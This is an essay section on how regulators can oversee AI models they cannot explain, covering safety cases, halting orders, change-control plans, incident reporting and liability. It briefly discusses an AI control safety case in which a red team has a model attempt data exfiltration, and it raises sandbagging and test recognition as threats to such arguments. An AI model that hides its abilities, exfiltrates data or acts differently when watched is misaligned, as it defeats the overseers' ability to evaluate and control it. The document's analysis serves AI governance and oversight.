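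The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. A regulator that accepts such a safety case is worse off than one that has none, because it becomes more confident without good reason.

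AI researchers have begun to adapt the method. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues outline an argument that an AI agent working inside an AI company could not smuggle out data, even if it tried. A red team makes the model try this in a simulated workplace, to test whether the company's safeguards stop it. The argument holds only if the red team has brought out the model's full ability, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company makes a cautious allowance for anything the test missed.

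A regulator can challenge each of those conditions separately. The sandbagging experiment is a reason to question the first, and a model's ability to recognise tests is a reason to question the second. This kind of argument also suits a system that nobody understands, because it only has to show that the safeguards would hold even if the model's intentions were bad.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a working example of the method. In 2025 the company argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low but not negligible risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, and METR broadly agreed. The method requires someone to attack the developer's reasoning, as METR did in May 2026 when it criticized a later report, but METR had no power to withhold approval.

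A regulator with that power would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Insisting on proof might mean that no frontier model passes, but accepting any well-written case would lead to longer documents without making anyone safer.

### Stopping what nobody can explain

A regulator can predict the effect of halting a model better than it can predict the model's behavior, as long as every copy is on servers that the developer controls, because a model that nobody is running can't harm anyone. Rost similarly argues that oversight of very capable systems weakens most where overseers have to follow the system's reasoning, and less where they intervene from outside. A halt comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people have copies.

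The US government used such a power in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone.

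The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to produce information useful for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier notice of a national security threat. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, and also a competitor, so officials had to weigh several possible motives for its disclosure.

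Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specifics. As Anthropic understood it, the method at issue was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any special method.

The government could halt the models without settling that dispute, but it could not know whether halting them was sensible. That depended largely on whether Fable gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Testers could have given the same request to several models and compared the answers. That comparison is a job for in-house evaluators, and it doesn't require a theory of how Fable works.

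On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Bove adds that the company promised to let federal authorities test frontier models before release. The halt therefore gave the government better access. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) points out that neither side detailed any technical changes, so it is unclear whether the halt made Fable safer.

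According to NDTV Profit, the halt also hurt Anthropic commercially, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. People who used Fable to find and repair security flaws lost access too, so the halt may have made some systems less safe. Another company that finds a weakness in a partner's model may now hesitate to tell officials.

Judge and Elahi warn in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* that a regulator that knows less than the industry may become too cautious or too trusting. Both mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a halt would cost $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the disaster would otherwise have more than a one in 500 chance of happening in that time. A regulator that can't tell a one in 50 chance from a one in 5,000 chance could be badly wrong whether or not it orders the halt.

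A regulator can limit the harm from a mistaken halt by keeping the first halt short and using the time to run a specified test. It also needs to give reasons for its orders. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. After such a dispute, people could suspect that an unexplained order was a punishment. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. If publishing confidential evidence would help attackers, officials could show it to a judge instead.

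### Limits, reports and liability

A regulator can also restrict how people use a system it can't inspect. According to Rost, the Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from letting the secret sentencing program COMPAS determine a sentence, and required written warnings about its limitations.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses a more flexible limit for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change-control plan with its device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but it needs a new review for other changes that could significantly affect safety.

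An AI developer might similarly get permission to update a coding agent as long as the agent gained no new tools and stayed below a set score in cyberattack tests. A plan like this for the MAX could have required a new review before Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and its engineers would then have had to tell the FAA about the 2016 redesign. But a change within the limits can still have unexpected effects, and AI models often gain abilities their developers did not plan. The limits therefore have to cover what a model can do as well as what the developer intends to change.

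A regulator can learn about problems that have already occurred by requiring companies to report them. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can notice that three developers have reported the same kind of failure without understanding how their models work. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it may argue that an incident wasn't serious enough to require a report.

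Protected employees can correct some of those omissions. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on another team might see a problem first and have less protection if she reports it.

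Liability makes developers pay for harm, so they have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. A revised European law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. It can sometimes do the same when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, so a victim may not have to explain how a model works when even its developer can't.

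Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a fifth of the loss. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but insurers would need some way to estimate the risk.

### Which designs cover each other's gaps?

| Design | The ignorance it addresses | What it leaves open |
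|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | The agency has evidence but can't interpret it | Facts that only the company has |
| Designees | Company staff know of a problem and the agency does not | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| Licensed assessors | The agency lacks the methods or staff to test every system | Leniency that no visible result exposes |
| Safety cases | The agency doesn't know where to look for danger | Hazards the developer has missed, and cases written as paperwork |
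| Change-control plans | The agency can't review every update | Unexpected effects of permitted changes |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | The agency doesn't know what has already gone wrong | Failures nobody has noticed or dares to report |
| Liability | The agency doesn't know which precautions are worthwhile | Harm larger than the company can pay for |
| Power to halt or restrict | Nobody can predict what the model will do | Whether the halt is worth its cost |

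Safety cases, designees and in-house testers work well together. A safety case requires the developer to commit to specific claims, designees can tell the regulator which unfavourable results are missing from it, and government testers can try to break the claim that matters most. If one of the three is missing, the other two lose much of their value. Without testers, for example, the regulator would hear about a doubtful result but could not find out whether it mattered.

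A regulator that uses licensed assessors also needs in-house testers to plant flaws that reveal which assessors are careless. Using both assessors and designees would help less if the developer paid them all, because the same commercial pressure could silence both groups.

A power to halt works better when the developer has agreed in advance what would trigger it. For example, the safety case for a nuclear reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland allowed for 350 cracks in its graphite core. The operator, EDF, shut the reactor for an inspection in March 2018 and estimated that the core had about 370 cracks. EDF could not restart it until August 2020, after the British nuclear regulator had accepted a new safety case that allowed for more cracks. Nobody had to argue in 2018 about whether the old limit applied, but the regulator needed graphite specialists to decide whether the new one was safe.
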